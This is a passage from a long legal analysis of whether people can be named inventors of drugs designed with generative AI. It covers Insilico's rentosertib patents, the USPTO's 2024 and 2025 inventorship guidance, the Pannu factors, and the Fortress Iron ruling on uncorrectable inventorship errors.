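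Setting tighter requirements could count as conception. For example, a chemist might draw three of a molecule's four rings, fix where they join, and ask a program for the best fourth ring from a list of ten. That chemist would have most of the structure in mind and could fairly say that the program only completed a calculation. Insilico's later rounds on TNIK may have been closer to this, like the second run in its CDK20 project, for which its scientists fixed the central ring system. But that ring system had come out of the first run, which weakens the company's case that its scientists conceived the molecule.

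### Did a person change the structure afterwards?

The argument against claim 5 relies on the factual premise that no person had rentosertib's structure first. This is the premise most likely to be false, because the early compounds needed redesigning. If a chemist drew the molecule before it appeared in any AI output, the argument fails.

The change could be small, since swapping a hydrogen atom for a fluorine atom makes a different compound. The chemist who thought of that swap would have been the first to have the new structure in mind. A challenger would reply that the software had supplied nearly everything else. A colleague who had supplied that much might well be a joint inventor, but lawyers disagree about whether the same contribution from software has any legal effect.

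If rentosertib instead came out of a later run of the software, which the published sources leave open, the premise is true.

### Is selecting or understanding a structure the same as conceiving it?

Even if the software produced rentosertib first, Insilico's scientists needed expertise to pick it out by choosing which compounds to make and comparing the test results.

However, running a project expertly does not make every idea in it one's own. In the Federal Circuit case *In re VerHoef* (2018), Jeff VerHoef had applied for a patent on a device to help dogs walk. A veterinarian had suggested the figure-eight loop that made it work, as Patently-O's *When Co-Inventors Fail to Cooperate* (2018) recounts. VerHoef admitted that the loop was essential, but claimed to be the sole inventor because he had kept "intellectual domination" of the work throughout. An old Patent Office decision supported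 him by allowing an inventor to accept someone else's suggestion even if it turned out to be the key to the whole problem.

The court rejected VerHoef's claim because the solution included the veterinarian's loop. The Practising Law Institute's *Federal Circuit Says Veterinarian’s Suggestion Covered Essential Patent Claim Element* reports that the court relied on the AZT case, which requires an inventor to have a specific, settled idea and a particular solution to the problem. Likewise, a company that adopts a structure from its software did not think of it merely because it was in charge. But VerHoef's mistake was leaving out another person, so his case differs from Insilico's, where there was no one else to name.

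The named inventors' best reply rests on this difference. By the time Insilico filed for the newer patent family in February 2021, its scientists knew rentosertib's structure, could make it and had tested it. They had a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention, as the definition requires. Ordinarily, someone who got such an idea from elsewhere is not its inventor, but to prove this a challenger has to show that another person conceived it earlier and passed it on. Software is not a person, and if there was no earlier conception, the first people to understand the structure and what it was good for were arguably the first to conceive it.

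Courts already treat accidental inventions in a similar way. A chemist who gets an unexpected product can be its inventor. In *MacMillan v. Moffett*, the judges noted that the law requires someone who produces an invention unintentionally to recognise it. The statute's phrase "invented or discovered" also fits a person who finds something valuable without designing it.

A chemist who finds an unknown compound in a flask has to work out what it is, whereas Chemistry42 presents a finished structure with a predicted binding strength and a rank. If understanding that structure were enough for conception, the first employee to open the file might be the inventor. *Mergenthaler* defines conception as "the complete performance of the mental part of the inventive act", and reading a result is a small part of that.

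This answer is convincing against someone who only reads the top line of a list. It is less convincing against scientists who spent months finding out which of many plausible structures was worth having, since nobody could have said before their work that rentosertib was the solution. But they mostly learned how well the compound performed, and under the AZT case that kind of knowledge counts as reduction to practice. Insilico could not consistently treat testing as confirmation when an outside laboratory does it and as conception when its own staff do. Current law therefore slightly favours the challenger, but the precedents all compare one person's contribution with another's, and a judge could reasonably refuse to extend them to software. Some reformers want Congress to settle the matter by making recognition a ground of inventorship.

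### Broad claims and the claim to rentosertib alone

Claims to whole families of compounds, such as those in the '160 patent, are easier to defend. A chemist can conceive a family, or genus, by having its general structure in mind, without picturing every molecule in it. A chemist who drew the four-ring skeleton would have conceived the genus, whatever software later did with it. A chemist who generalised from a few compounds supplied by a program would also have contributed something to the idea.

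Sequeira and Tsang consider it well settled that conceiving one compound in a genus can count as conceiving the genus, but conceiving the genus does not count as conceiving any particular compound in it. Under that rule, Insilico would need a human to have designed only one compound in the genus. But the rule developed in disputes over who invented first, and a court might apply it less generously if software had designed all the compounds that mattered. The court might also give little credit to someone who merely listed the usual chemical variations on a molecule a program had designed.

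A challenger would also struggle to prove that software generated these structures first, because the scientists' paper may not cover the work behind the 2019 filing.

Claim 5 of the '197 patent is more vulnerable to challenge. Unless a chemist drew rentosertib first, Insilico must persuade a court that the scientists conceived the structure by selecting and understanding it, or that making it took a method beyond ordinary skill. Sequeira and Tsang foresee this situation, in which a company keeps its claim to a family of compounds but has trouble defending its claim to the one that software invented and that turned out to be the best drug. A valid claim to the family would limit the damage, because it would still stop rivals from selling rentosertib, but the broad claim is also easier to invalidate on other grounds.

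### DN1, an antibiotic with less human input

The same premises are harder to reject in the case of DN1, an antibiotic that Aarti Krishnan and colleagues described in the journal *Cell* in 2025. They used generative models to design molecules against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes skin and blood infections, and gave the models no chemical fragments to start from. The models generated almost 30 million structures. Filters removed nearly all of them using criteria the researchers had set, and 22 were synthesized and tested. DN1 was among the most potent.

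The researchers chose the bacterium and the criteria for DN1, but apparently had no part of the molecule in mind before it appeared. Their instructions constrained its shape even less than Insilico's two binding features constrained rentosertib's. There is also no sign of a long redesign like the one through which chemists may have contributed to rentosertib's structure. If DN1 is the molecule as generated, researchers claiming it by its structure would have to base their inventorship on having selected it or on an unusually difficult synthesis.

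Filters did most of the narrowing from 30 million molecules to 22, and writing a filter for low toxicity is closer to stating a goal than to thinking of a molecule. The researchers' choice among the remaining molecules counts more toward conception if they studied each structure than if they took whatever a laboratory could make. In the antiperspirant case, the inventor was the person who thought about 69 compounds individually, and the person who struck nine off the list had no claim to inventorship.

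### Adalimumab and the advantage of a good hypothesis

The last example is an old drug used for idiopathic multicentric Castleman's disease, a rare disorder in which the lymph nodes swell and severe inflammation can damage organs. In a 2025 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Melanie Mumau and colleagues identified signalling by tumour necrosis factor (TNF), a protein that promotes inflammation, as a possible target. In parallel, an AI system had scored how likely each drug approved in the United States was to treat each disease, and it ranked adalimumab highest for this one. A patient for whom other treatments had failed then took adalimumab and went into long-term remission.

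Chemists had known adalimumab for decades, so a patent could cover only the new use. As with AZT, conceiving that use requires a definite idea of giving this drug to patients with this disease, and knowing the drug's structure is irrelevant.

The software deserves only part of the credit for finding adalimumab among thousands of drugs, because the researchers' hypothesis alone would have ruled out most of the others, and for a reason they understood. Adalimumab is a TNF blocker and one of the best-selling drugs in history. A doctor who had decided to block TNF would have had about five established drugs to choose from, with adalimumab near the top of any list.

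A claim to treating the disease with any TNF blocker would therefore seem to have human inventors, if the researchers reached that idea from their own data. For a claim limited to adalimumab, the order of events matters more. If one of the researchers had already thought of the drug, the ranking only confirmed the idea, as the NIH's test did for AZT. If nobody had thought of it before it appeared in the program's ranking, a challenger could argue that the specific idea came from the program. The researchers could answer this much better than DN1's designers could, because getting from "block TNF" to "try adalimumab" takes only ordinary skill, while getting from "kill this bacterium" to the structure of DN1 takes more than that.

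## Tool or joint inventor: the US Patent Office's guidance

In cases on conception, courts compare one person's contribution with another's, so patent examiners had no rule for an idea that came partly from software. In February 2024 the US Patent Office (USPTO) told examiners to ask whether the people had contributed enough, using a test that courts had developed for joint inventors. In November 2025 it withdrew those instructions and told examiners to treat AI as a tool.

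### The Pannu factors

The test for joint inventors comes from a dispute about plastic lenses that surgeons implant in the eye. Small arms hold the lens in place, and their pointed ends tended to snag nearby tissue. In April 1980 Jaswant Pannu applied for a patent on a lens whose arms ended in smooth loops. That October he met William Link, the president of a lens manufacturer, who suggested making the whole lens from a single piece of plastic. Pannu patented the one-piece lens as its sole inventor, and Link was surprised to learn this when Pannu's lawyers later offered his company a licence.

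Pannu sued another manufacturer, Iolab, and won more than $670,000. In the Federal Circuit's *Pannu v. Iolab Corp* (1998), the judges set the award aside because the jury should have had the chance to decide whether Link was a joint inventor. They listed three things a joint inventor must do, now known as the Pannu factors:

1. Contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention.
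2. Make a contribution whose quality is not insignificant beside the invention as a whole.
3. Do more than explain well-known ideas or the state of the art to the real inventors.

Someone who fails any one of these is not a joint inventor. The words "or reduction to practice" cover only the rare cases of simultaneous conception and reduction to practice, so they do not make someone an inventor for merely building another person's invention.

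Iolab also argued that Link was the only inventor, because Pannu had already described the loops in letters to manufacturers. The judges disagreed, since Pannu had contributed his own ideas to the collaboration. Neither man needed to have thought of the whole lens alone, because together they had thought of all of it. If software supplies part of an invention, the people involved may not have thought of all of it, even together.

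### The 2024 guidance: a significant human contribution

An executive order by President Biden told the Patent Office to explain how examiners should handle inventorship when people use AI. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) accepted that an AI system may do things that would make a person an inventor if a person did them. The Office would still grant a patent if at least one person had contributed significantly to each claim. If nobody had, the applicant had to cancel or amend the claim. The Office wanted to reward human ingenuity without "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity".

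Examiners were to use the Pannu factors to judge whether a person's contribution was significant, even if only one person had worked with the AI. The Office wrote that this "follows" from the factors, but it doesn't quite, because a person who worked alone with a program has no co-inventors. Courts use the factors to decide whether someone should be named alongside other inventors, and the last factor refers to "the real inventors".

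The Office added five principles:

- Using AI does not prevent a person from being an inventor.
- Having a goal or presenting a problem to an AI system is not enough. Constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution to a specific problem may be.
- Making what the AI proposed, or recognising its value, is not enough by itself, particularly if the value would be apparent to any skilled person. Changing the output significantly may be enough, and so, in some situations, may a successful experiment with it.
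- People who design, build or train an AI system to solve a specific problem may be inventors of what it produces, if their work was a significant contribution to the result.
- Owning or overseeing an AI system does not make anyone an inventor.

The principle about people who build AI systems relies on *Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020), a Federal Circuit case about treating cancer with antibodies against PD-1, a protein on immune cells. The court held that two scientists were joint inventors of the treatment, although they had not thought of using the antibodies against tumours. They had discovered that human tumours carry a partner protein, PD-L1, and that the interaction between the two proteins holds back the immune response. The Office called such a contribution an "essential building block". But in that case other people used the discovery to complete the idea, whereas a generative program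 may complete it without another person.

### Marisa, Naz, Lauren and Raghu

The Office illustrated its principles with hypothetical cases. In one, *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, a professor called Marisa wants a prostate cancer drug that binds to a mutated form of the androgen receptor but not to the normal form. The receptor is a protein that responds to male hormones. Her university has a program that predicts how strongly a compound will bind to a protein. Lauren, the lead data scientist, trained the program on the university's past experiments and maintains it.

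Marisa asks Raghu, an AI expert, to run the program on about 20,000 compounds from public datasets she suggests. Raghu enters them in the only format the program accepts and sorts them by score. Marisa picks the top six for testing. The Office then gives two alternative endings.

In one, Marisa's colleague Naz makes all six compounds and finds that the most promising one also binds to the normal receptor, which could cause side effects. Marisa and Naz work out how to change its structure and produce a more selective compound. The Office concluded that both are inventors of the new compound, because they turned the program's output into something different and Marisa recognised what they had made. Raghu isn't an inventor, because entering data and sorting a list took only ordinary skill. Lauren isn't one either, because she trained the program for general use rather than for Marisa's problem.

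In the other ending, Raghu builds a new generative program called Molecule Optimizer. He and Marisa have noticed that compounds that bind well often fail later because they are toxic or because the body absorbs them badly or breaks them down too fast. Marisa chooses five properties, sets an ideal range for each and combines them into one score. Raghu trains a neural network to predict the score. Molecule Optimizer converts a compound into a list of numbers, adjusts the numbers to raise the predicted score, and converts the result back into a chemical structure. Marisa makes and tests some of the early compounds it proposes, and Raghu uses her results to fine-tune the program.

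Raghu then enters the six compounds and gets six altered ones back. Marisa makes them and finds that one is the best candidate. This time the Office named Raghu and Marisa, but still not Lauren, as the inventors of that compound. Molecule Optimizer was an essential building block, and Raghu and Marisa had built it to solve this very problem.

Nobody changed the winning molecule after Molecule Optimizer produced it, and apparently nobody had its structure in mind beforehand. The Office nevertheless found that Raghu and Marisa had contributed significantly to its conception, and that Marisa completed the conception when she recognised its use. This finding is hard to reconcile with the older cases, in which knowing what a compound should do is different from conceiving the compound. It also strongly favoured companies like Insilico, whose software may produce a drug's exact structure.

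### The 2025 guidance: AI as an instrument

The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), signed by the Office's new director, John Squires, rescinds the 2024 guidance "in its entirety". It does not mention the drug example, but that example depends on the approach that Squires withdrew.

The Office now holds that the Pannu factors apply only when several people may be joint inventors. An AI system isn't a person and can't be a joint inventor, so the factors don't apply when one person works with AI. Examiners should regard AI systems as tools, comparable to laboratory equipment or research databases, even though these systems may, in the Office's words, "generate ideas".

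If only one person worked with AI, the examiner should therefore ask the usual question of whether that person conceived the invention. The person must have had every feature of the claim in mind and be able to describe the invention in detail. If several people worked with AI, the examiner applies the Pannu factors to each of them as though they had used any other software.

The Office also dealt with applications from countries that might allow AI inventors. If a foreign application lists a person and an AI system, the US version must list only the person. If it lists only an AI system, the applicant can't use the foreign application's earlier filing date in the United States.

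Both notices rest on the same Federal Circuit decisions, so Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the change to a new administration. They compare it to a "point of emphasis" in sport, where the rules stay the same but officials enforce them differently. They think Squires wants examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents.

Read literally, though, the 2025 test is stricter than the 2024 test in one respect. Someone who thought of half a molecule and took the rest from a program could have passed the 2024 test if their contribution was significant, but the 2025 test requires them to have conceived the whole molecule. This may rarely matter in practice, because examiners presume that applicants have named the right people. They also did so under the 2024 guidance, but it told them to weigh any evidence to the contrary and to reject claims without a significant human contribution,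 and the 2025 guidance has no such instruction.

The Office did not explain when a person must have the idea. Almost any competent user of AI will qualify as an inventor if they only have to understand the software's output by the time the company files for a patent, but many won't if the idea has to come from them.

Most of the notice fits the lenient reading better, but a passage on plant patents supports a stricter one. To patent a new plant, a person must have helped to create it, not only noticed that it was unique and reproduced it. The Office added that the same rule applies to plants that people invent with AI. The rule comes from the law on plants, so it doesn't settle the matter for molecules, but it shows the Office requiring more than recognition in one case.

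### What applicants have to disclose about AI

The 2025 guidance does not require applicants to disclose that they used AI. But under a general rule, 37 CFR 1.56, inventors, their lawyers and others closely involved in an application must still give the Office any information they know of that is material to whether the invention can be patented.

In 2024 the USPTO reminded applicants that this rule covers inventorship. For example, they might have to disclose evidence that an AI system had made the contribution credited to a named inventor. The office suggested that patent lawyers ask their clients whether and how they had used AI, and it told examiners they could demand information if they had good reason to doubt a named inventor's contribution. Even so, it expected applicants would rarely need to submit anything about inventorship.

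Squires withdrew those reminders but did not change the rule. If AI is a tool, using it is ordinarily no more material than using a spreadsheet. But a company that knew no person had conceived its molecule, and didn't say so, would still be withholding information the examiner needed.

Lawyers expect opponents to make accusations of this kind. Manatt's *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance with New Guidance* advises litigators to prepare the argument that AI functioned like any other software, so its use wasn't material. It also advises them to prepare for claims that an AI tool had found earlier publications that the inventor should have disclosed, or that the applicant withheld analyses the AI had produced. In Westlaw's hypothetical lawsuit, a generic manufacturer argues that no human invented the drug and that its owner misled the Patent Office.

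### The rentosertib team under both tests

The '197 patent is older than both notices, so its examiner applied neither. The two tests can still lead to different conclusions about claim 5, which appears to cover only rentosertib.

Under the 2024 guidance, the scientists who set the requirements for the molecule would have had a reasonable case for being named as inventors. The two binding features that Ren and colleagues specified are much closer to a prompt designed to draw out a particular solution than to a general request for a TNIK blocker.

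If a chemist worked out the changes that turned the early compounds into rentosertib, that chemist was in the same position as Marisa and Naz when they redesigned their compound. If Chemistry42 worked them out, the closest comparison is Molecule Optimizer, which was meant to fix much the same faults. Chemistry42 was a general product, not built for TNIK, so Insilico could not rely on having built the program, as Raghu did. But Marisa's contribution included choosing the properties and their ideal ranges. An Insilico chemist who did the same for rentosertib could have claimed similar credit, though not for accepting the software's default settings.

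The 2025 guidance matters less if a chemist drew rentosertib first, since that person conceived the structure under either test. The two tests give different answers if the structure first appeared in the software's output. Under the 2024 guidance, several partial contributions, such as the requirements, the choice of properties and the decisive experiments, could together support a claim to the molecule. The 2025 guidance again requires complete conception, and those contributions do not amount to conceiving a chemical structure. The scientists would have to argue that they conceived rentosertib by understanding it, and the outcome would depend on the timing question the Office left open.

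| Role in the project | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Chose fibrosis and TNIK | Not enough alone | Not enough alone |
| Set the binding site and pharmacophore | Possibly an inventor | Probably not on this basis alone, as many structures fit |
| Selected rentosertib after tests | Possibly, if the experiments were decisive | Possibly, if understanding the output counts as conception |
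| Drew rentosertib's structure, if anyone did | Inventor | Inventor |
| Made or tested compounds on instructions | Not an inventor | Not an inventor |
| Built Chemistry42 for general use | Not an inventor | Not an inventor |
| Adapted a model specifically to TNIK, if anyone did | Possibly an inventor | Less likely |

The people who built Chemistry42 are in Lauren's position unless they did something specific for this project. Aliper, Aladinskiy and Zhavoronkov, who are named on the patent, co-wrote the paper that introduced the software, but they can't rely on that work to be inventors of rentosertib. Chemistry42's models adapt to each project as they learn from their scores, but they do this automatically, and the credit for steering them would go to whoever set the scoring.

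Someone who had adapted a model to TNIK by hand would have a weaker claim to be a co-inventor now than in 2024. Squire Patton Boggs' *New inventorship guidance on AI-assisted inventions* (2025) suggests that the creators of AI systems are less likely to count as co-inventors if the Office regards them only as toolmakers. The law firm still advises companies to assess whether their AI experts are inventors. That advice is sensible because *Dana-Farber* remains good law, and a court could apply it to someone who built a program for one problem.

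### Wang's criticisms of the 2024 guidance

Joanna Wang of Insilico published her assessment of the 2024 guidance a few months before the Office withdrew it. She welcomed the guidance overall because it confirmed that companies could patent AI-assisted drugs and that both drug scientists and AI experts could be inventors. She also reported that examiners and companies had come to treat it as a standard, including when negotiating deals, although it was not law. She criticized it from the point of view of a company that makes AI software and sells access to it.

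Wang thought the drug example far too simple. Lauren's program gives each compound a single number, whereas the users of a platform like Chemistry42 have to balance criteria that can conflict. So many people take part that it is hard to separate their contributions. Wang also argued that the Office gave too much weight to synthesizing compounds, which drug companies often pay contractors to do. She was right about this, because the Office listed synthesis among Marisa and Naz's significant contributions even though, under its own principles, making a compound is not enough to qualify someone as an inventor.

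Wang was also unsure what "quality" meant in the Pannu factors, and asked whether greatly reducing the time or cost of finding a drug might count. It probably shouldn't, because the factors measure a contribution to the claimed invention, and a claim to a compound covers the same molecule however long it took to find.

Her next concern was service contracts. Drug companies pay AI companies to find targets or design molecules, and the client normally owns all the results. Raghu was not an inventor when he only ran a program as instructed, but in real projects the AI company's staff discuss the science with the client, review the output and solve problems. If that work satisfies the Pannu factors, the staff are inventors, and their employer may demand part of the patent or a higher fee. The client could avoid this by limiting the AI company to following instructions, but would then lose much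 of the expertise it was paying for.

A contract can deal with ownership in advance, so this looks more like a dispute about price than a flaw in the guidance. Squires's notice didn't end the dispute, because examiners still apply the Pannu factors to people from different companies. Bloomberg Government similarly complains that the 2025 guidance works well for one inventor with a tool but doesn't address collaborative drug research or the differences between AI models.

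Wang's last major objection was about the people who build the models. The Office had said they might be inventors if they built a system for a specific problem. But developers usually try to make predictions more accurate in general, and rarely set out to produce one particular kind of molecule. Wang argued that either almost none of them would qualify, or only those with the narrowest assignments would, and the people behind the most widely useful models would not be recognised. She wanted the Office to consider recognising general-purpose work as well.

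This is the weakest of her criticisms. Patent law doesn't make the manufacturer of a microscope a joint inventor of whatever biologists find with it. A company that builds AI models can charge for their use and try to patent the software. Her proposal would also make the problem with service contracts worse. If building a general model were enough, Insilico's programmers might have a claim to be inventors of every molecule a client designed with Chemistry42, and few drug companies would agree to that.

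### Does the tool label answer the question?

Jorge Goldstein and David Holman, of the patent law firm Sterne Kessler, have a more basic objection to the 2025 guidance. *AI Is Inventing Molecules* (Goldstein and Holman, 2026) argues that the Office merged the question of who conceived an invention with the separate question of who may legally be named as its inventor. The court in *Thaler* answered only the second, ruling that an AI system cannot be named. It doesn't follow that the person using the system conceived everything in the claim.

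They apply this to rentosertib. In their view, the software seems to have gone beyond routine experimentation by generating structures that completed the idea, so the scientists' conception may have been incomplete without it. They add that they don't have all the facts and aren't giving a legal opinion on any real patent.

The Office kept the questions partly separate, since a lone user of AI must still meet the ordinary standard of conception. But it described AI systems as tools "used by the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention", which assumes that such a person exists. It did not explain what examiners should do if no human conceived the invention, whereas in 2024 it had told applicants to cancel or amend the claim. Goldstein and Holman are right on this point.

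Their own argument also has a gap. They reason that if software supplied the structure, the human's conception must be incomplete. The named inventors' best reply is that software is not a person, so it could not have conceived the structure first.

The best defence of the tool view builds on that reply by pointing out that patent law has never required inventors to work everything out by themselves. The USPTO cites *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1853), in which the Supreme Court considered the help that Samuel Morse had with the telegraph. The Court held that it made no difference whether an inventor learned something from books or from conversations with experts. In *Dana-Farber*, one of the scientists used an automated tool to search a database of biological sequences, then ran experiments to find out which tumours carried PD-L1. The court counted this as his contribution, and no one suggested that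 it should count for less because he had used a search tool.

Treating generative models as tools has practical advantages. Examiners don't have to compare a chemist's contribution to an idea with a program's, when they usually have no evidence about either, and researchers don't risk their patents by using a better tool.

This defence is persuasive when AI searches, predicts or checks, but less so when the claimed invention is the software's output. Both notices cite a 1985 case for the rule that inventors may use "the services, ideas, and aid of others". In 2024 the USPTO quoted more of the sentence, which is about help "in the process of perfecting" an invention, but in 2025 it left those words out. Someone who is perfecting an invention already has one, so the fuller quotation describes a chemist who uses software to improve a molecule, but not one who receives the finished molecule from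 software.

Sequeira and Tsang accept that researchers who use AI as a tool remain the rightful inventors, but warn that companies may lose their rights if they cross an "undefined threshold" and let AI replace the human role. The Office has not defined that threshold, and it could not settle the question because neither its 2024 nor its 2025 guidance binds the courts. The Office said in 2024 that its guidance did not have the force of law, and Goldstein and Holman make the same point about the 2025 guidance, citing a Federal Circuit judge's view that agency guidance cannot displace statutes or court decisions.

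A judge hearing a challenge to rentosertib's patents would therefore begin with the statute and the cases on conception. The judge might find the Office's reasoning persuasive, but Insilico could not win just by showing that its patents complied with the guidance.

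## What happens when a patent names the wrong inventors

If a court decided that one of Insilico's patents named the wrong inventors, the patent would not necessarily be invalid. US law lets the owner correct most mistakes in the list of inventors, as long as there is a right person to name.

### Correcting the list

It is often hard to decide who contributed to an idea, and honest people get it wrong. Before 1952, leaving out a joint inventor could invalidate a US patent. Congress then added section 256 to the patent statute, under which naming the wrong inventors does not invalidate a patent if the owner can have the list corrected.

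Mueller and Kickel, writing in the law firm newsletter *The Precedent*, describe two ways to correct a patent's list of inventors. Under section 256(a), the Patent Office corrects the list if everyone involved applies together, so a newly added inventor has to sign. Under section 256(b), a court can order the correction even if people disagree, but it must first notify "all parties concerned" and give them a hearing. A correction can add a name, remove one or replace the whole list.

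Courts are generous in allowing corrections to the inventors named on a patent. In *Egenera v. Cisco* (2020), a company removed an engineer from its patent, then asked to restore the engineer's name when the trial judge found that the engineer had been an inventor. The Federal Circuit allowed it. The court held that even a dishonest "error" can be corrected, because Congress had deleted the requirement that the mistake be free of deceptive intent, though deception carries a separate penalty.

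Correction can still be expensive. An added inventor becomes a part-owner unless a contract provides otherwise, and any part-owner of a US patent can license it without asking the others. In *Ethicon v. U.S. Surgical* (1998), the company accused of infringement found an electronics technician whom the patent had left out, bought a licence from him and had the court add him as an inventor, which led to the lawsuit's dismissal.

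Insilico runs less risk of this because its scientists have probably signed their rights over to the company. If a chemist not named on the '197 patent turned out to have drawn rentosertib, adding that person would solve the problem.

### *Fortress Iron*: an inventor nobody could find

On 2 April 2026, a three-judge Federal Circuit panel considered what happens when a patent's owner can't correct the list of inventors. The case, *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc*, concerned vertical cable railing panels for outdoor living spaces (Alston & Bird, *Patent Case Summaries April 8, 2026*).

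According to Schwabe's *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* (2026), the owner of Fortress, which designs railings and fences, had the idea for the design in 2013 and developed it with an employee and a Chinese partner company. Two of the partner's employees, Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, contributed to the final design. Fortress obtained two patents without naming either of them as an inventor. Huang had left the partner company in 2016 without providing contact details.

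Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, in January 2021. Digger learned about Lin and Huang during the lawsuit, and Fortress agreed that both were joint inventors. Fortress added Lin through the Patent Office but could not find Huang, so it asked the court to add him without his involvement. The trial judge refused and held both patents invalid.

IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026) reports that Fortress argued on appeal that Huang was not a "party concerned" because being named could only benefit him. Judge Alan Lourie replied that the statute covers parties concerned, not just people who stand to lose money, and that nobody knew whether Huang would benefit. Notice and a hearing were "a prerequisite to relief, not a mere formality".

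Fortress also argued that a patent needs to name only one true inventor, since section 101 offers a patent to "whoever invents". Lourie answered that "whoever" does not mean "less than all". Under section 256, an error in naming inventors doesn't invalidate a patent if the owner can correct it, and he inferred that an error the owner can't correct does. The inference is sound, because Congress would have had no reason to write this protection if a wrong list of inventors never invalidated a patent.

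In May, Fortress Iron's *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026) asked the court to reconsider its ruling. Fortress pointed out that Huang had no financial stake in the patents, because his rights had belonged to his employer under Chinese law and the employer had transferred them to Fortress. Fortress warned that the ruling gave every joint inventor a "kill switch", since an employee who moved to a competitor could destroy the patent by refusing to be named.

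The point about Huang's lack of a stake is fair, and it makes the result look harsh. The warning about a kill switch goes too far, because section 256(b) entitles a joint inventor to notice and a hearing but doesn't require the inventor's consent. A judge could hear the objection and add the name anyway.

In a footnote, Fortress reported that it had found Huang after the ruling and had asked the Patent Office to add him. The Office had not yet done so when Fortress filed its petition on 4 May. Fortress might therefore have been able to correct the error that led to the loss of its patents if it had searched harder for him.

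### Could AI cause an error that nobody can correct?

Fortress could have added Huang as an inventor if it had found him in time, but no owner can add an AI system, because *Thaler* limits inventorship to humans. Goldstein and Holman, the lawyers who criticised the 2025 guidance, base their main warning on this difference.

Goldstein and Holman imagine software that contributes so much to an invention that a person in its place would be a joint inventor. In that case, the people named on the patent had only part of the idea, so Goldstein and Holman consider the list of inventors wrong. Nobody can correct it, because the law has no way to add the software. Under *Fortress Iron*, the patent is invalid from the day the Patent Office grants it.

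Less than two weeks after the ruling, Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) made the same connection for software that people write with AI. Steptoe applied it to rentosertib. If the AI conceived the invention, there would be no human to add in its place. Steptoe calls this "a live validity issue" but takes no position on whether Insilico's patents have the problem.

*Fortress Iron* requires an owner to list every inventor. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* takes the ruling to mean that any "person or entity" that is a true inventor must be on the patent. This step in the argument is weak because section 100(f) defines an inventor as an individual, and under *Thaler* software is not an individual. If five people contributed to an invention and the patent lists all five, no inventor is missing and there is nothing to correct.

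A challenger could avoid this difficulty by arguing only that the listed people did not invent what the claim covers, without mentioning a missing inventor. Section 256 also covers the error of naming people who are not inventors. How well this argument works depends on whether people conceived part of the invention or none of it.

If no person conceived any of it, correcting the list would mean deleting every name, and a patent can't exist without an inventor. The patent would then be invalid, but a court could reach that result without the argument about uncorrectable errors, since section 101 offers patents only to those who invent or discover something. *Fortress Iron* also helps the challenger in another way. Section 102(f) used to deny a patent to anyone who "did not himself invent" the claimed subject matter. Congress repealed it for newer applications, so patent owners could argue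 that naming the wrong people no longer mattered. Fortress tried a version of this argument, and the Federal Circuit rejected it.

If people conceived only part of the invention, the outcome is much less certain. Suppose a chemist designs three of a molecule's four rings and a program supplies the last one. The chemist plainly contributed, but the statute refers to "the individuals collectively who invented or discovered the subject matter", and a court could read this in two ways. It might require the listed people to have conceived everything in the claim between them, as Pannu and Link had with their lens. Or it might treat the phrase only as an instruction about which people to name, so that the program's help would not count against them.

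The second reading fits better with how patent law has treated other non-human sources. Selman Waksman and Albert Schatz held the US patent on streptomycin, an antibiotic made by a soil bacterium. No human designed the molecule, and nobody thought the patent had left out an inventor. The comparison is imperfect because Waksman and Schatz had to find and isolate an unknown substance, whereas a program outputs a finished drawing of the molecule. Even so, Insilico would have the stronger argument if its chemists designed a substantial part of rentosertib. Congress set no penalty for using non-human help, and the stricter reading would endanger patents on inventions for which people did most of the thinking.

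### A challenge by a generic drug maker

No court or patent tribunal appears to have decided a challenge of this kind by early December 2026. Steptoe noted as rentosertib entered Phase 3 that no court or agency had yet determined how much of a molecule's conception must happen in a person's mind.

Suppose the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves rentosertib in 2030. Because the drug is a new compound, a generic manufacturer could apply four years later to sell a copy and declare that the patents on the drug are invalid. If Insilico sued within 45 days, the FDA generally couldn't approve the copy for at least 30 months while the court considered the case. The manufacturer wouldn't have to claim that it invented the drug, because anyone sued for infringement can argue that the patent is invalid. The first company to bring such a challenge can earn six months without competition from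 other generic applicants, so profitable drugs attract challengers.

The Patent Office offers the manufacturer little help. Its most popular procedure for challenging patents, inter partes review, is limited to arguments that earlier patents or publications disclosed the invention or made it obvious. Post-grant review allows more kinds of argument, but only within nine months of the patent's issue. For the '197 patent, that period ended in September 2023.

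In court, the manufacturer would have to prove invalidity by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The Supreme Court confirmed this requirement in *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011). Courts also presume that a patent names the right inventors. If the evidence about who or what first produced rentosertib's structure remained as inconclusive as it is now, Insilico should win. But the manufacturer could demand software logs and laboratory notebooks, and question the named inventors under oath about when they each first saw the structure.

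Press releases would be the easiest evidence to obtain but probably the least valuable, because the people who write them rarely witness the laboratory work. A lawyer could still ask a named inventor whether the drug's "chemical structure was designed with generative AI", as Insilico wrote in a release that Steptoe quotes.

The *Nature Biotechnology* paper would carry more weight because some of the named inventors wrote it. The manufacturer would point to the 30 generative models, and Insilico would point to the scientists' choice of binding site and pharmacophore. They would also disagree about where rentosertib came from. Steptoe interprets the paper to mean that it was among the structures the software returned, while Stepan and Meanwell think it came from a later redesign. Because careful readers interpret the paper so differently, it is unlikely to be clear and convincing evidence,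 which helps Insilico.

The article by Wang, Insilico's general counsel, could weaken the company's fallback defence that a chemist became an inventor by working out a difficult synthesis. Wang writes that synthesis in AI drug discovery is often "a standard follow-up step", and that inventorship should depend on who "conceptualized the compound". Wang was making a general point about the 2024 guidance, but someone challenging the patent would quote it.

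### Insilico's records

The company's internal records would matter more than anything it has published. According to Wang, Insilico has introduced a process for keeping detailed logs or memos of team members' key decisions, insights and contributions throughout a project. The records should be complete enough to show how each named inventor satisfied the Pannu factors, particularly by contributing to conception. Wang also recommends regular reviews by scientists and lawyers, and written policies for recording what people and AI systems each contributed, but does not say that Insilico has adopted either.

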